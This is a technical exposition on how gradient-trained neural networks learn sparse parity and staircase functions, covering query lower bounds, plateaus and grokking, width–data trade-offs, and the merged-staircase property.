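Like other methods that rely on averages, the mechanism still works when some labels are wrong. With 49% of the labels flipped at random, 2% of the gap remains, and a learner needs about 2,500 times as many examples. Barak and colleagues still trained a network of 100 ReLU units to learn a parity of three out of 50 inputs from such labels. Gaussian elimination would fail on these labels, so the result is good evidence that SGD on these networks does not carry out elimination.

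### Sign SGD and the query limit

The convergence theorem uses about nᵏ⁺¹ examples in total, n² times as many as finding S requires. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) closed this gap up to logarithmic factors in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, using sign SGD. Sign SGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. In their version, a weight does not move if its gradient is below a threshold.

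The hidden units compute zᵏ instead of a ReLU. The derivative of zᵏ is k·zᵏ⁻¹, which contains products of at most k - 1 different inputs. Its coefficients of order k + 1 are therefore exactly zero, and so is the population gradient for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight, the population gradient initially has magnitude k!, while the gradient on a single example typically has magnitude about k·n^((k-1)/2). Averaging this noise away takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples for fixed k.

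The starting weights are again +1 and -1, and the output weights stay fixed at random values of +1 or -1. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 - η at each step, where η is the step size. In about half of the units, the output weight equals the product of the signs of the k relevant weights. In these units, each relevant weight gains exactly the η that it loses to decay, so it stays at +1 or -1, while the irrelevant weights shrink towards zero. In the other units, all the weights shrink. The relevant weights never grow in this version, but they come to dominate because the other weights decay.

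With k = 2, for example, what remains is a multiple of

(x₁ + x₂)² + (-x₁ - x₂)² - (x₁ - x₂)² - (-x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

For general k, the surviving units cover the 2ᵏ sign patterns in roughly equal numbers, and one unit per pattern gives 2ᵏ·k! times the parity. The theorem requires a width of 2^Θ(k), which is exponential in k but independent of n. It also requires batches of nᵏ⁻¹ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of k log n steps.

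Kou and colleagues count one query for every gradient coordinate on every example. Multiplying about nᵏ⁻¹ examples by n inputs and 2^Θ(k) units gives about nᵏ queries for fixed k, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. We can also count each batch average as one query. At least τ²·(n choose k) queries are then needed, which is only about n at a precision of τ² ≈ n^(-(k-1)). Sign SGD makes a constant multiple of n such queries per step, and a number of steps proportional to log n is enough. By either count, a method that uses only averages can do little better than sign SGD.

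Kou and colleagues mention two limitations of this match, which are that it is restricted to polynomial activations and that sign SGD depends on the coordinates. The activation zᵏ has to fit the target, so k must be known in advance. If the inputs were rotated before reaching the network, S would no longer correspond to k separate weights in each unit. Sign SGD is not necessary for k = 2. Kou and colleagues credit Glasgow with a 2023 proof that ordinary SGD on ReLU networks learns these parities from about n examples, again up to logarithmic factors.

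### Trading width for precision

A unit with n equal weights has a weak signal because the k - 1 inputs that matter are only a small part of its sum. A unit that starts with s nonzero weights computes a majority of s inputs, and its gap is on the order of s^(-(k-1)/2). This signal is stronger, but only units whose s inputs include the right ones have it. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) shows in theory and in experiments that sparse starting weights, together with a wider hidden layer, reduce the number of examples needed. Width acts as a parallel search, because more units mean a better chance that one starts with the right inputs.

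*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) works out the limit of this exchange. The learner in the paper queries gradient coordinates, receives each one with an error of up to τ, and leaves its hidden weights unchanged as long as every answer is zero. If the hidden layer is too narrow, there are at least two different targets for which zero is within τ of the true answer to every query, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

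In their theorem, Singh and colleagues measure width by the effective width R, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all hidden units to a given accuracy. They don't use the number of units because copies of a unit provide no more information than the unit itself. The scaling for parities follows from the query limit. R distinct units provide about R·n different gradient coordinates, and the learner needs about τ²nᵏ of them, so R must be at least on the order of τ²nᵏ⁻¹.

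A construction with sparse units comes close to this limit. Each unit receives a pool of s inputs, and the pools overlap so that every set of k - 1 inputs lies inside at least one pool. This takes on the order of (n/s)ᵏ⁻¹ log n units, and a single round of gradients then identifies S. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, ignoring constants, a unit that receives nearly all the inputs needs τ² ≈ 10⁻⁶, or about a million examples. Pools of 100 inputs need only τ² ≈ 10⁻⁴, or about 10,000 examples, but the network then needs around 700 units.

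Averaging N fresh examples gives τ² ≈ 1/N, so the limit becomes N·R ≈ nᵏ⁻¹ up to logarithmic factors. A network could then make up for a small width by training for longer. This step from precision to training time is only an approximation, because the hidden weights change during training, so successive examples no longer give estimates of the same gradient. The lower limit of τ²nᵏ⁻¹ is also proved only for an effective width that ignores the signs of the weights. For arbitrary signed weights, Singh and colleagues proved a weaker limit of τ²nᵏ⁻², and they do not know whether training could benefit from the difference.

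In experiments on parities of three inputs, with n = 5, 7, 9 and 11, the effective width, added up over all steps until the network reached a given accuracy, grew roughly like n², as the time version predicts. This is weak support, since the largest n is only about twice the smallest and the method gives only an upper estimate of the effective width. For n = 10, greater effective width kept shortening the time to fit the training data, but beyond a certain point it no longer shortened the time to generalise.

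### Why the error falls suddenly

None of the results so far explains why error curves stay flat for most of training and then drop. To explain this, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler network, the disjoint-PolyNet, whose training they could follow exactly. It divides the n inputs into k blocks of equal size, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums. They assume that each block contains exactly one relevant input. This rules out some sets of relevant inputs but leaves most of the difficulty. With 300 inputs in three blocks of 100, a million of the 4.5 million possible triples remain.

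Let wⱼ be the weight on the relevant input in block j. With the correlation loss, the gradient for a weight in block i is minus the average of the product of the label, that weight's input and the sums of all the other blocks. When these sums are multiplied out, the only product of inputs that matches the label is the one containing the relevant input from every block. The population gradient is therefore zero for every irrelevant weight. For the relevant weight in block i, it is minus the product of wⱼ over all the other blocks j.

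Suppose all weights start at 1 and the steps are infinitesimally small. The relevant weights then stay equal, and for k = 3 their common value w grows at the rate w′ = w². The solution is w = 1/(1 - t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, while the irrelevant weights stay at 1.

To get the accuracy, compare w with the other 99 inputs in its block. Their sum is typically about √99 ≈ 10 in size. If it is smaller than w, the block's sum has the sign of its relevant input. If it is larger, the sign is as likely to be wrong as right, and one such block is enough to turn the whole prediction into a coin flip. If q is the probability that the other inputs sum to less than w in size, the accuracy is ½ + ½q³. Approximating the sum of the 99 inputs by a normal distribution gives these values:

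| Time t | Relevant weight w | Probability q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.38 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.69 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.96 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 50 | almost 1 | almost 100% |

In the first half of training, the relevant weights double, but accuracy rises by only about a fifth of a percentage point. The weights reach 10, the typical size of the other inputs' sum, 90% of the way through training. Accuracy climbs from 66% to 94% in the next 5% of training.

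There are two reasons for this. First, the relevant weights grow faster as they get larger, because the gradient for each is the product of the others. Second, accuracy depends on all three blocks at once. While w is small, q is roughly proportional to w, so the advantage over guessing is proportional to w³. Doubling w multiplies this advantage by eight, but the advantage starts so small that the increase doesn't show on an error curve. Once w exceeds the typical sum of the other inputs, q quickly approaches 1 and the error disappears.

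For general k, the equation is w′ = wᵏ⁻¹, and when the weight reaches size b, the fraction of time left before it becomes infinite is b^(2-k). With blocks of m inputs, the accuracy becomes noticeable when b is on the order of √m, so the remaining fraction is on the order of m^(1-k/2). Barak and colleagues proved this for k of at least 3, with random signs or Gaussian starting weights, provided the product of the relevant starting weights is positive. With four blocks of 100 inputs, the weight reaches 10 only after 99% of the time. If the starting weights are all +1 or -1 and the product is negative, the relevant weights shrink towards zero under the same equation, and the network never learns the parity. For k = 2, the weight grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite in finite time, and the theorem does not apply.

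The gradient signal becomes much stronger during the plateau. At the start of the three-block example, the gradient for a relevant weight averages 1, but its typical size on a single example is about 100. Averaging over 10,000 examples reduces the noise to the size of the signal. When w reaches 10, the average gradient is 100 and its typical size on a single example is about 200, so four examples are enough.

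Actual SGD has to get through the early part of the plateau with noisy gradients. Barak and colleagues proved that it can on the disjoint-PolyNet with any batch size, even one example per step, if the step size adapts to the weights. The signal adds up faster than the noise, and the irrelevant weights never exceed 1.5 in size. The proof requires m^(2k-1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, far more than the m^(k-1) examples needed to detect the first signal. Much of the excess arises because the step size is set small enough for the largest gradient any example could produce. At the start, that gradient is about m^(k-1) in size, while a typical one is about the square root of that.

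## Experiments that reveal progress behind a flat loss

Barak and colleagues designed the disjoint-PolyNet so that they could solve its training exactly. To find out whether other networks also learn gradually during the plateau, they trained 15 main configurations on sparse parities. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with ReLU or zᵏ as the activation. Eight had a single hidden unit with an oscillating activation, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, which lets one unit represent a parity. The last output the product of k weighted sums, each over all n inputs.

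The experiments covered each configuration with n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, three loss functions, three distributions of starting weights and eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, for a total of 13,365 combinations. Each combination had 25 trials at each of four learning rates (step sizes). A trial succeeded if the network classified all 8,192 test examples correctly within 100,000 steps. For every combination, at least 20% of the trials succeeded at one or more of the learning rates.

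This standard is lenient, since a combination could pass with 20 failures out of 25 at its best learning rate, but training rarely failed when batches were large enough. Results were more fragile outside the 15 main configurations. Like the networks with only k hidden units, transformers (the architecture behind large language models) needed batches of at least 16 examples. They learned only a few small parities with plain SGD, so Barak and colleagues trained them with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients.

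The problems were also small. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 candidate sets, fewer than the 100,000 steps allowed, so success within that limit doesn't show that SGD does better than trying candidates at random.

### Random search or gradual amplification

We would expect a flat error curve followed by a sudden drop if the noise in SGD moved the weights at random until they happened to compute the parity. Barak and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

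The probability that a network with random weights comes close to a sparse parity shrinks exponentially in n, so wandering at random through weight space would take exponentially long, even for small k. On small problems, the observed training times grew like a power of n, with a larger power for larger k. This rules out random wandering through weight space, but not a random search over sets of k input bits, which would also take about nᵏ steps.

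The distribution of training times rules out that search too. If every guess had the same small chance of success, about 0.7% of runs would finish within the first 1% of the median time, or 6,900 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished in much less than the median time, though some took much longer.

They also repeated training from the same starting weights with different random batches. The training times were similar, whereas different starting weights gave very different times. If batch noise were driving a search, changing the batches should have changed the training time much more.

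Finally, the effect of width is evidence against a random search, which would speed up in wider networks because ten times as many units could try ten times as many candidates at once. Barak and colleagues varied the hidden layer from one unit to three million for parities of three out of 30, 40 or 50 inputs, with 1,000 runs per setting. Beyond a certain width, training got no faster. More units mainly reduced the number of runs that took exceptionally long. With n = 50 there are only 19,600 possible sets of three inputs, so the widest network had about 150 units per candidate, and its loss still went through a plateau.

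Together these results are strong evidence against random search, at least for the sizes tested, but weaker evidence about how training time scales. At larger n, training times grew faster than the power law that fitted the small problems. Barak and colleagues count this as further evidence against exhaustive search, which would not behave this way. But it also means we can't extrapolate the favourable scaling from small problems, at least with a constant learning rate.

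One hypothesis is that SGD moves the weights too early. It updates them after every batch, so it computes later gradients at weights that have drifted from their starting values, where the signal that identifies S, the set of relevant input bits, may be weaker. If the hypothesis is right, it would be better to leave the weights at their starting values until enough examples had accumulated to reveal S.

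### Measuring the hidden progress

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity computed from the state of training that helps predict the remaining time. Under this broad definition, even a program that tests candidate sets in a fixed order has a progress measure, namely the number of sets it has tested. The existence of a progress measure therefore rules out only searches without memory. To learn how SGD finds S, we need to know what a particular measure responds to.

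One of their measures is weight movement, the largest change in any first-layer weight since the start of training. Over many steps, a consistent gradient adds up faster than noise. If a weight's average gradient is 1% of the noise in a single step, the gradient and the noise contribute equally to its movement after 10,000 steps, and after a million steps the gradient's contribution is ten times as large as the noise's. In their experiments, weight movement when training on a parity was clearly distinguishable from weight movement when training on pure noise, while the loss was still flat.

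Weight movement can be computed without knowing S, but it shows only that some weight is moving consistently. It doesn't identify the relevant inputs or show how much further the weights have to go, and Barak and colleagues did not work out how it should grow over time. Plotting the individual weights is more informative, although one needs S to know which weights to watch. In their plots, the weights on the relevant inputs grew gradually, and the loss fell visibly only after these weights had overtaken all the others.

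They also measured the Fourier gap directly. For small n, they averaged the gradient over all 2ⁿ inputs, then subtracted the largest gradient among the irrelevant coordinates from the largest among the relevant ones. This definition is looser than the one in their theory, because a positive gap guarantees only that at least one relevant coordinate has a larger gradient than every irrelevant one. In ten runs with a single sine unit, the gap was positive at the start, though somewhat smaller than the majority function's, and it grew during training.

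Gradual amplification predicts this growth, and it occurs in a network quite unlike the disjoint-PolyNet. But no theorem explains the growth, and a single sine unit is very different from a layer of ReLU units. The measurement also covers only small n.

Some networks show no plateau when trained on a sparse parity. Barak and colleagues trained layers of zᵏ units on a parity of three out of 50 inputs. With 1,000 units and large batches, the error fell steadily from the beginning, and it fell faster with more units or larger batches. ReLU networks had a plateau at every batch size. The plateau therefore depends on the activation as well as the parity, but the reason is unknown.

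### Memorising first and generalising later

A network trained on a fixed set of examples can fit all of them while its accuracy on new examples stays near chance. After a long time, that accuracy can jump to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Barak and colleagues produced grokking on parities by changing only the number of training examples for a network of 100 ReLU units. With many examples, training and test error fell together. With too few, the network never learned the parity. Grokking occurred at intermediate numbers of examples. Stronger weight decay let the network generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped it from learning at all.

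In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks of 1,000 ReLU units on 1,000 examples of a parity of three out of 40 inputs. At intervals during training, they removed the hidden units with the smallest incoming weights, as many as they could without changing any of the network's predictions. The number of remaining units fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In five runs, it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8.

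Merrill and colleagues then traced these few units back through training. Until shortly before the jump, the units' weights had about the same average norm as the weights in the rest of the network or in a random group of the same size. Then their norm grew rapidly while most other units shrank. After the jump, the small group could reproduce the network's predictions by itself, while the rest of the network reproduced them less and less well. They describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training set and a sparse one that computes the parity.

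They believe the norm growth causes the jump but did not test this, for example by preventing those units from growing. They also suggest that the network assigns one unit to each pattern of the three bits, which would explain the groups of eight. They constructed a variant that needs only six units. None of the runs appeared to find the even smaller network with three ReLU units and a constant. The group sizes alone are weak evidence for a particular computation, since groups with very different weights can have the same number of units.

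In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that useful learning happens before the jump, while the norms are still stable. They found this by separating the network's representation (the outputs of its last hidden layer) from its readout (the final layer, which turns those outputs into a prediction). They trained networks on the same size of parity, on addition modulo 113 and on combining permutations of five objects.

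They assessed the representation by its critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions a random subspace can have such that, when the hidden outputs for two labels are projected onto it, a flat boundary still separates the labels at least half the time. A lower value means the labels are easier to separate.

In every combination of task and architecture, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy started to rise. This early fall was roughly 20% to 80% of the total on training examples, but only 5% to 50% on test examples. The representation was therefore already improving during the plateau, but at the lower end of these ranges most of the improvement came during or after the jump in accuracy.

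Meanwhile the readout was mostly fitting the training set. Chou and colleagues measured how closely similarities in the representation matched the labels on training and on test examples. The closeness of each match indicates how much the readout's updates help with those examples. The gap in favour of the training examples was typically largest after training accuracy had reached 100% and before test accuracy began to rise. It was much smaller in control runs without grokking.

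These results are compatible with the stable norms that Merrill and colleagues observed. If a unit has 40 equal weights and those on the three relevant inputs double, its norm grows by only 11%. A unit can therefore favour the relevant inputs well before its norm stands out.

Changing how the gradients are used can also shorten the delay. The hidden layer's gradient is a matrix with one row per unit and one column per input. Like any matrix, it is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and plain SGD moves fastest along the strongest ones. Egalitarian gradient descent (EGD) gives all the patterns the same strength and leaves their directions unchanged. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) compared EGD with SGD on three parities. The table gives the epochs (passes through the training set) and time each method needed to reach 95% accuracy.

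| Target | SGD, epochs | EGD, epochs | SGD, seconds | EGD, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 400, k = 2 | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28 |
| n = 100, k = 3 | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36 |
| n = 50, k = 4 | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 51 |

EGD needed 16 to 72 times fewer epochs but was only 2.5 to 14 times faster, because splitting the gradient into patterns takes extra computation at every step. A variant that needs less computation only rescales each column, so that all inputs receive equally large updates. It reached 95% after 520 epochs for k = 2 and 120 for k = 3, but never reached it for k = 4.

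Plain SGD can spend far longer on the plateau than the training set requires. It is less clear whether the plateau on parities occurs because training is faster in some directions than in others. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob proved that unequal speeds cause a delay in a linear model with two inputs, one of which varies much less than the other. Training is slow along the weaker input, and equalising the speeds removes the delay. In a parity problem all inputs vary equally, so any difference in speed must come from the network or the labels. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob measured unequal gradient strengths in a network learning modular addition rather than parity.

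### Exchanging data, width, time and luck

The delay also depends on how many examples and hidden units are available. Edelman and colleagues derived a version of the query limit that includes both. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps and τ the error in each gradient coordinate. For training to succeed with a probability above δ on every parity of k inputs, it must satisfy

r · T / τ² > (δ/2) · (n choose k).

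Since 1/τ² is roughly the number of examples, the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples has to exceed a certain fraction of the number of candidates, and more of one can make up for less of another. That fraction is proportional to the success rate δ. For n = 100 and k = 4 there are 3.9 million candidates, so the product must be at least 980,000 for a success rate of one half, but only 19,600 for a success rate of 1%.

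This limit is far too weak to predict what real networks need. A layer of 1,000 units with 100 inputs has about 100,000 weights, so ten steps would satisfy it. Edelman and colleagues therefore mapped the trade-off with about 200,000 training runs. They varied n from 50 to 300, the number of training examples from 100 to a million and the width from 10 to 100,000 units, with k = 3 or 4. They ran each setting 50 times for 100,000 steps and counted a run as successful if its error on 10,000 new examples was at most 10%.

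Wider networks learned from fewer examples. With some training sets, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% as the width increased, and extra width never reduced it by more than chance could explain. For n = 100 and k = 4, some networks succeeded in 96% to 98% of runs with only 2,000 examples. A unit with equal weights would need about three million examples to reduce the noise in its gradient to the size of the signal.

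Lucky starting weights can account for much of this difference. Edelman and colleagues also started units with only two nonzero weights, which worked better in wide networks than the standard starting weights. For n = 100 and k = 4, one in 825 such units has both weights on relevant inputs, so a layer of 10,000 units contains about 12 of them. For these units, training only has to find the other two relevant inputs. In their theory, starting with two nonzero weights reduces the number of examples needed from order n³ to order n. The proof covers only one training step and adds tiny weights on all the other inputs, because without them the population gradient would be zero.

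A whole network can provably learn the parity when its units start with more than k nonzero weights. With s nonzero weights per unit, it needs (n/s)ᵏ units and n²·(s/k)ᵏ⁻¹ examples, up to constants and a logarithm. For k = 4, making s ten times smaller multiplies the required width by 10,000 and divides the required number of examples by 1,000.

They tested the role of luck by training 100 units, each with two nonzero starting weights, on a parity of five out of 50 inputs. After training, they kept only the five units with the largest weights, reset those units to their starting weights and trained them again with different batches. These five learned quickly, but when they were given new random starting weights, most of the networks did not. The original starting weights therefore gave the five units an advantage, though identifying those units took a complete training run.

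The supply of data probably explains why width helps here even though Barak and colleagues found that extra width eventually stops shortening training. With fresh examples at every step, the noise keeps averaging out, so ordinary units also find S in the end and lucky ones only find it sooner. A fixed training set has a fixed sampling error, which further passes over the data do not reduce. A unit whose signal is too weak may then never find S, so the network depends on having a few units with a stronger signal.

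In some settings of Edelman and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose with the number of training examples, fell, and then recovered at much larger numbers. The training-set sizes at which this happened seemed to depend on the amount of weight decay, but the cause is unknown. Near the smallest training sets that worked, networks with fewer examples needed many more steps.

They also tried wide networks on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, such as credit records and particle physics measurements. Greater width usually improved accuracy there too, especially with little data, but it did not make networks the best method for small datasets. The best network had a lower error than the best random forest, a combination of many decision trees, on seven tasks with all the data but on only two with 1% of it.

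### Predicting the jump

For these quantities to give a warning, they must change before test accuracy does, and one must be able to compute them without knowing the solution. Most of them fail one of these conditions:

| Quantity | What one needs to compute it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the relevant inputs | S | During the plateau |
| Fourier gap | S and all 2ⁿ inputs | During the plateau |
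| Weight movement | The starting weights | During the plateau |
| Norm of the final sparse subnetwork | The trained network | Shortly before the jump |
| Number of units needed for the predictions | The training inputs | At the jump |
| Critical dimension | Labelled examples | Partly before the jump |

Only weight movement and the critical dimension meet both conditions, and neither is a reliable forecast. Weights also move when a network memorises. Merrill and colleagues found that the units most active during memorisation grew slightly before the jump and then died out, so early movement can come from units that play no part in the final solution.

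The critical dimension doesn't always fall before test accuracy jumps. Chou and colleagues repeated an earlier grokking experiment on images of handwritten digits, with unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available training images. The critical dimension rose throughout the period before the jump, yet test accuracy later climbed to about 80%. They regard this as a spurious case of grokking, because the unusual setup had first damaged the representation.

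A real test would fix a threshold in advance and apply it to new runs, including some that never generalise, but none of these parity experiments did this. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob mention a 2023 proposal by Notsawo and colleagues to predict grokking from the spectrum of the early learning curve, which would require no knowledge of the solution. In the parity experiments, runs from the same starting weights take about equally long, so training time can be predicted well, but only after completing one run.

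On a parity, an early signal in the weights would also make a forecast unnecessary, because we could read the solution from the weights. In the three-block disjoint-PolyNet with equal starting weights, the relevant weights are twice as large as all the others halfway through training, when accuracy is still 50.2%. We could pick the largest weight in each block and check the resulting parity on 20 labelled examples. A wrong parity would have about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 labels. This works because we know the solution is a set of inputs and large weights mark its members. If we didn't know what form the solution takes, we wouldn't know which weights to look at.

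## Staircase functions: how easy terms lead to hard ones

When the whole target is a sparse parity such as z₁z₂z₃, the first signal in the gradient shrinks like a power of n, and training has to amplify it. The staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ contains the same product, but its first term gives a signal whose size does not depend on n. In a single hidden unit, the weight on z₁ grows in response and creates a signal for z₂, and the weights on z₁ and z₂ together create one for z₃.

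### A unit whose weights start at zero

Take a hidden unit that contributes a·σ(w·x) to the network's output, where σ is a smooth activation and a is an output weight that we hold fixed. All the weights in w start at zero. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weight on input i at the rate

wᵢ′ = a · (average of f(x) · xᵢ · σ′(w·x)).

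For small w·x, a Taylor expansion turns σ′ into a polynomial:

σ′(w·x) = m₁ + m₂(w·x) + ½m₃(w·x)² + ...

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the first three derivatives of σ at zero.

At the start, w·x is zero and σ′ equals the constant m₁. The average of f(x)·xᵢ is the target's Fourier coefficient on input i alone, which is 1 for z₁ and 0 for every other input. So only w₁ moves, and after time t it reaches a·m₁·t.

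Now σ′ also contains m₂w₁z₁. Multiplying the target by z₂ gives z₁z₂ + z₁ + z₁z₃, and the middle term, z₁, correlates with m₂w₁z₁. The weight on z₂ therefore grows at the rate a·m₂·w₁ and reaches a²m₁m₂t²/2.

Once w₁ and w₂ are nonzero, the squared term of the expansion contains m₃w₁w₂z₁z₂. Multiplying the target by z₃ gives z₁z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂, which also contains z₁z₂. The weight on z₃ therefore grows at the rate a·m₃·w₁·w₂ and reaches a⁴m₁²m₂m₃t⁴/8 by time t.

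These formulas keep only the largest term for small t. For a = 1 and the activation eˢ, whose derivatives at zero all equal 1, they give:

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |

Weights on irrelevant inputs stay at zero. If xⱼ is irrelevant, every term in the product of the target and xⱼ contains xⱼ, while σ′ does not depend on xⱼ because wⱼ is zero.

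If the target is z₁z₂z₃ alone, every gradient is exactly zero and stays zero. The gradient for w₁ contains the target times z₁, which is z₂z₃, and every part of σ′ that correlates with z₂z₃ has the factor w₂w₃. Both weights are zero, so w₁ does not move, and by symmetry neither do w₂ and w₃. Training the output weight doesn't help either, because the unit outputs the constant σ(0), which is uncorrelated with the target.

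In an actual network the weights start at random values of about 1/√n, so w₂w₃ is about 1/n. SGD has to amplify this weak signal to learn a parity of three inputs.

### From the staircase property to the merged-staircase property

In 2021, Abbe and colleagues defined the staircase property. A function has it if every term with two or more inputs contains another term of the function with exactly one input fewer. They proved that a deep network can learn any such function in time polynomial in the number of inputs n, the number of terms and the range of the coefficients, even if some terms contain all n inputs.

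The network and its training are unusual. Its connections are sparse and random, so a unit almost never has more than two active inputs, and each unit squares its weighted sum. Squaring is enough to multiply two ±1 inputs, because (x₁ + x₂)²/2 - 1 = x₁x₂. The algorithm trains one unit at a time, adds noise to escape saddle points, and then sets small weights to zero.

On the three-term staircase, a unit connected to x₂ and the constant 1 stays at zero, because the target has no x₂ term. The first unit connected to x₁ and 1 learns x₁, which leaves an error of x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A later unit that receives its output and x₂ can then reduce the error by computing x₁x₂, and another does the same by computing x₁x₂x₃.

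More ordinary networks also seem to learn the terms in this order. In Abbe and colleagues' ten-term experiment, which used plain SGD, the Fourier coefficients of the network's output rose in order of degree (the number of inputs in the term) up to the tenth.

They also conjectured that gradient descent can't learn a staircase from the top down. Suppose a staircase lacks its lower terms but still goes up to the product of all n inputs. A statistical query algorithm can start from the top, since there is only one such product, and find each smaller term by removing one input at a time, with at most n queries per term. According to the conjecture, gradient descent on a network without special structure can't learn these functions when many terms are missing and many remain.

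The merged-staircase property, from 2022, is less strict. Let S₁, ..., Sₘ be the sets of inputs in the terms with nonzero coefficients. The function has the property if we can order these sets so that

|Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ ... ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)| ≤ 1 for every i.

In words, each term contains at most one input that appears in no earlier term. Its other inputs need not all appear in the same earlier term.

| Function | New inputs per term, in the best order | Staircase | Merged staircase |
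|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | no | yes |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | no | yes |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 2 | no | no |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 2, 1 | no | no |

### What a number of examples proportional to n can buy

The 2022 theorem covers networks with one hidden layer in the mean-field regime. The output of such a network is the average of its units' contributions, so with very many units, no single one has a noticeable effect. Training adjusts each unit's weights in response to the error of the whole network, which depends only on how the weights are distributed over the units. Physicists similarly replace the forces between individual particles with an average force. The randomness of individual units averages out, and the distribution of weights follows a deterministic equation.

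For large n, the equation simplifies further. The relevant weights start at about 1/√n, which tends to zero, while the irrelevant inputs together add Gaussian noise of constant size to each unit's sum. The equation then describes a network that takes only the relevant inputs and whose weights on them start at zero, as in the calculation above.

Training time here means the number of steps times the step size. To keep the sampling noise in all n weights small, the step size has to be at most proportional to the batch size divided by n. A training time of T then takes about T·n examples, which is proportional to n if T stays fixed as n grows. Abbe and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to n is enough exactly when the simplified network can reach an arbitrarily small error.

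The bound on the difference between SGD and the simplified equation grows with training time T like the exponential of T⁷, so it gives no useful guarantee for long runs. In practice, the two agreed much more closely than the bound guarantees. On a four-term staircase with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and batches of 150, the equation tracked SGD until the network had learned the function.

If a function lacks the merged-staircase property, some terms are left over when we put as many as possible into a valid order. Each leftover term contains at least two inputs that appear in none of the ordered terms, since otherwise we could add it to the order. The gradient for the weight on any of these inputs therefore always contains a factor from this same group of weights. These weights all start at zero, so they stay there. The network's output never depends on these inputs, so its mean squared error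 can't fall below the sum of the squared coefficients of the leftover terms. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the error starts at 2 if the network initially outputs zero, and never falls below 1.

This holds for any bounded smooth activation, step-size schedule and amount of weight decay, so the property is necessary. But the argument is about the limit of large n. For a fixed n, the weights start slightly away from zero and SGD eventually learns the remaining terms, but the number of examples it needs grows faster than n.

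### Why almost all merged staircases are learnable

For simple staircases, whose terms are z₁, z₁z₂, z₁z₂z₃ and so on, Abbe and colleagues also proved the converse. They briefly train the hidden weights with the output weights fixed, then train the output weights with the hidden weights fixed. The second phase is linear regression on the hidden units' outputs, so it succeeds if these outputs are varied enough.

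All hidden weights start at zero, so at first the units differ only in their output weight a, a random number between -1 and 1. In the three-term example, a unit's weights on z₁, z₂ and z₃ grow in proportion to a, a² and a⁴. To leading order, the unit's correlation with a parity is proportional to the product of the weights involved, which gives a³ for z₁z₂, a⁵ for z₁z₃ and a⁷ for z₁z₂z₃. As in binary counting, the eight subsets of the three inputs give eight different powers, from a⁰ to a⁷. Different powers are linearly independent, so the second phase can combine the units into any function of the three inputs. It could even fit z₁z₂z₃ alone, which the same network could not have learned if trained on it from the start.

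For merged staircases in general, the theorem covers almost all choices of coefficients, but not every choice. If we fix which terms appear and draw their coefficients from a continuous distribution, the network can learn the resulting function with probability 1. The proof uses a polynomial activation of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant inputs. For three inputs, the degree is about 17 million. Abbe and colleagues extend the result to other smooth activations under a technical condition.

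The exceptions they found are symmetric. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ stays the same if we swap z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄ at the same time. The weights on z₁ and z₂ start equal and receive equal gradients, so they remain equal in every unit, and so do the weights on z₃ and z₄. The network therefore gives z₁z₃, z₂z₃, z₁z₄ and z₂z₄ the same coefficient c, but their coefficients in the target are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The lowest mean squared error it can reach is 1, at c = ½, compared with 4 for a network that always outputs zero.

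Symmetry can also prevent a network from learning a target that equal weights could represent. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ depends only on the sum of its inputs, so units with equal weights can compute it. Yet in a simulation of the simplified equation, the error did not approach zero. When Abbe and colleagues changed the coefficients of z₂ and z₃ to 0.99 and 1.01, the network learned the function. Some symmetric functions, such as z₁ + z₂, can be learned without such a change, but no one has fully described which ones.

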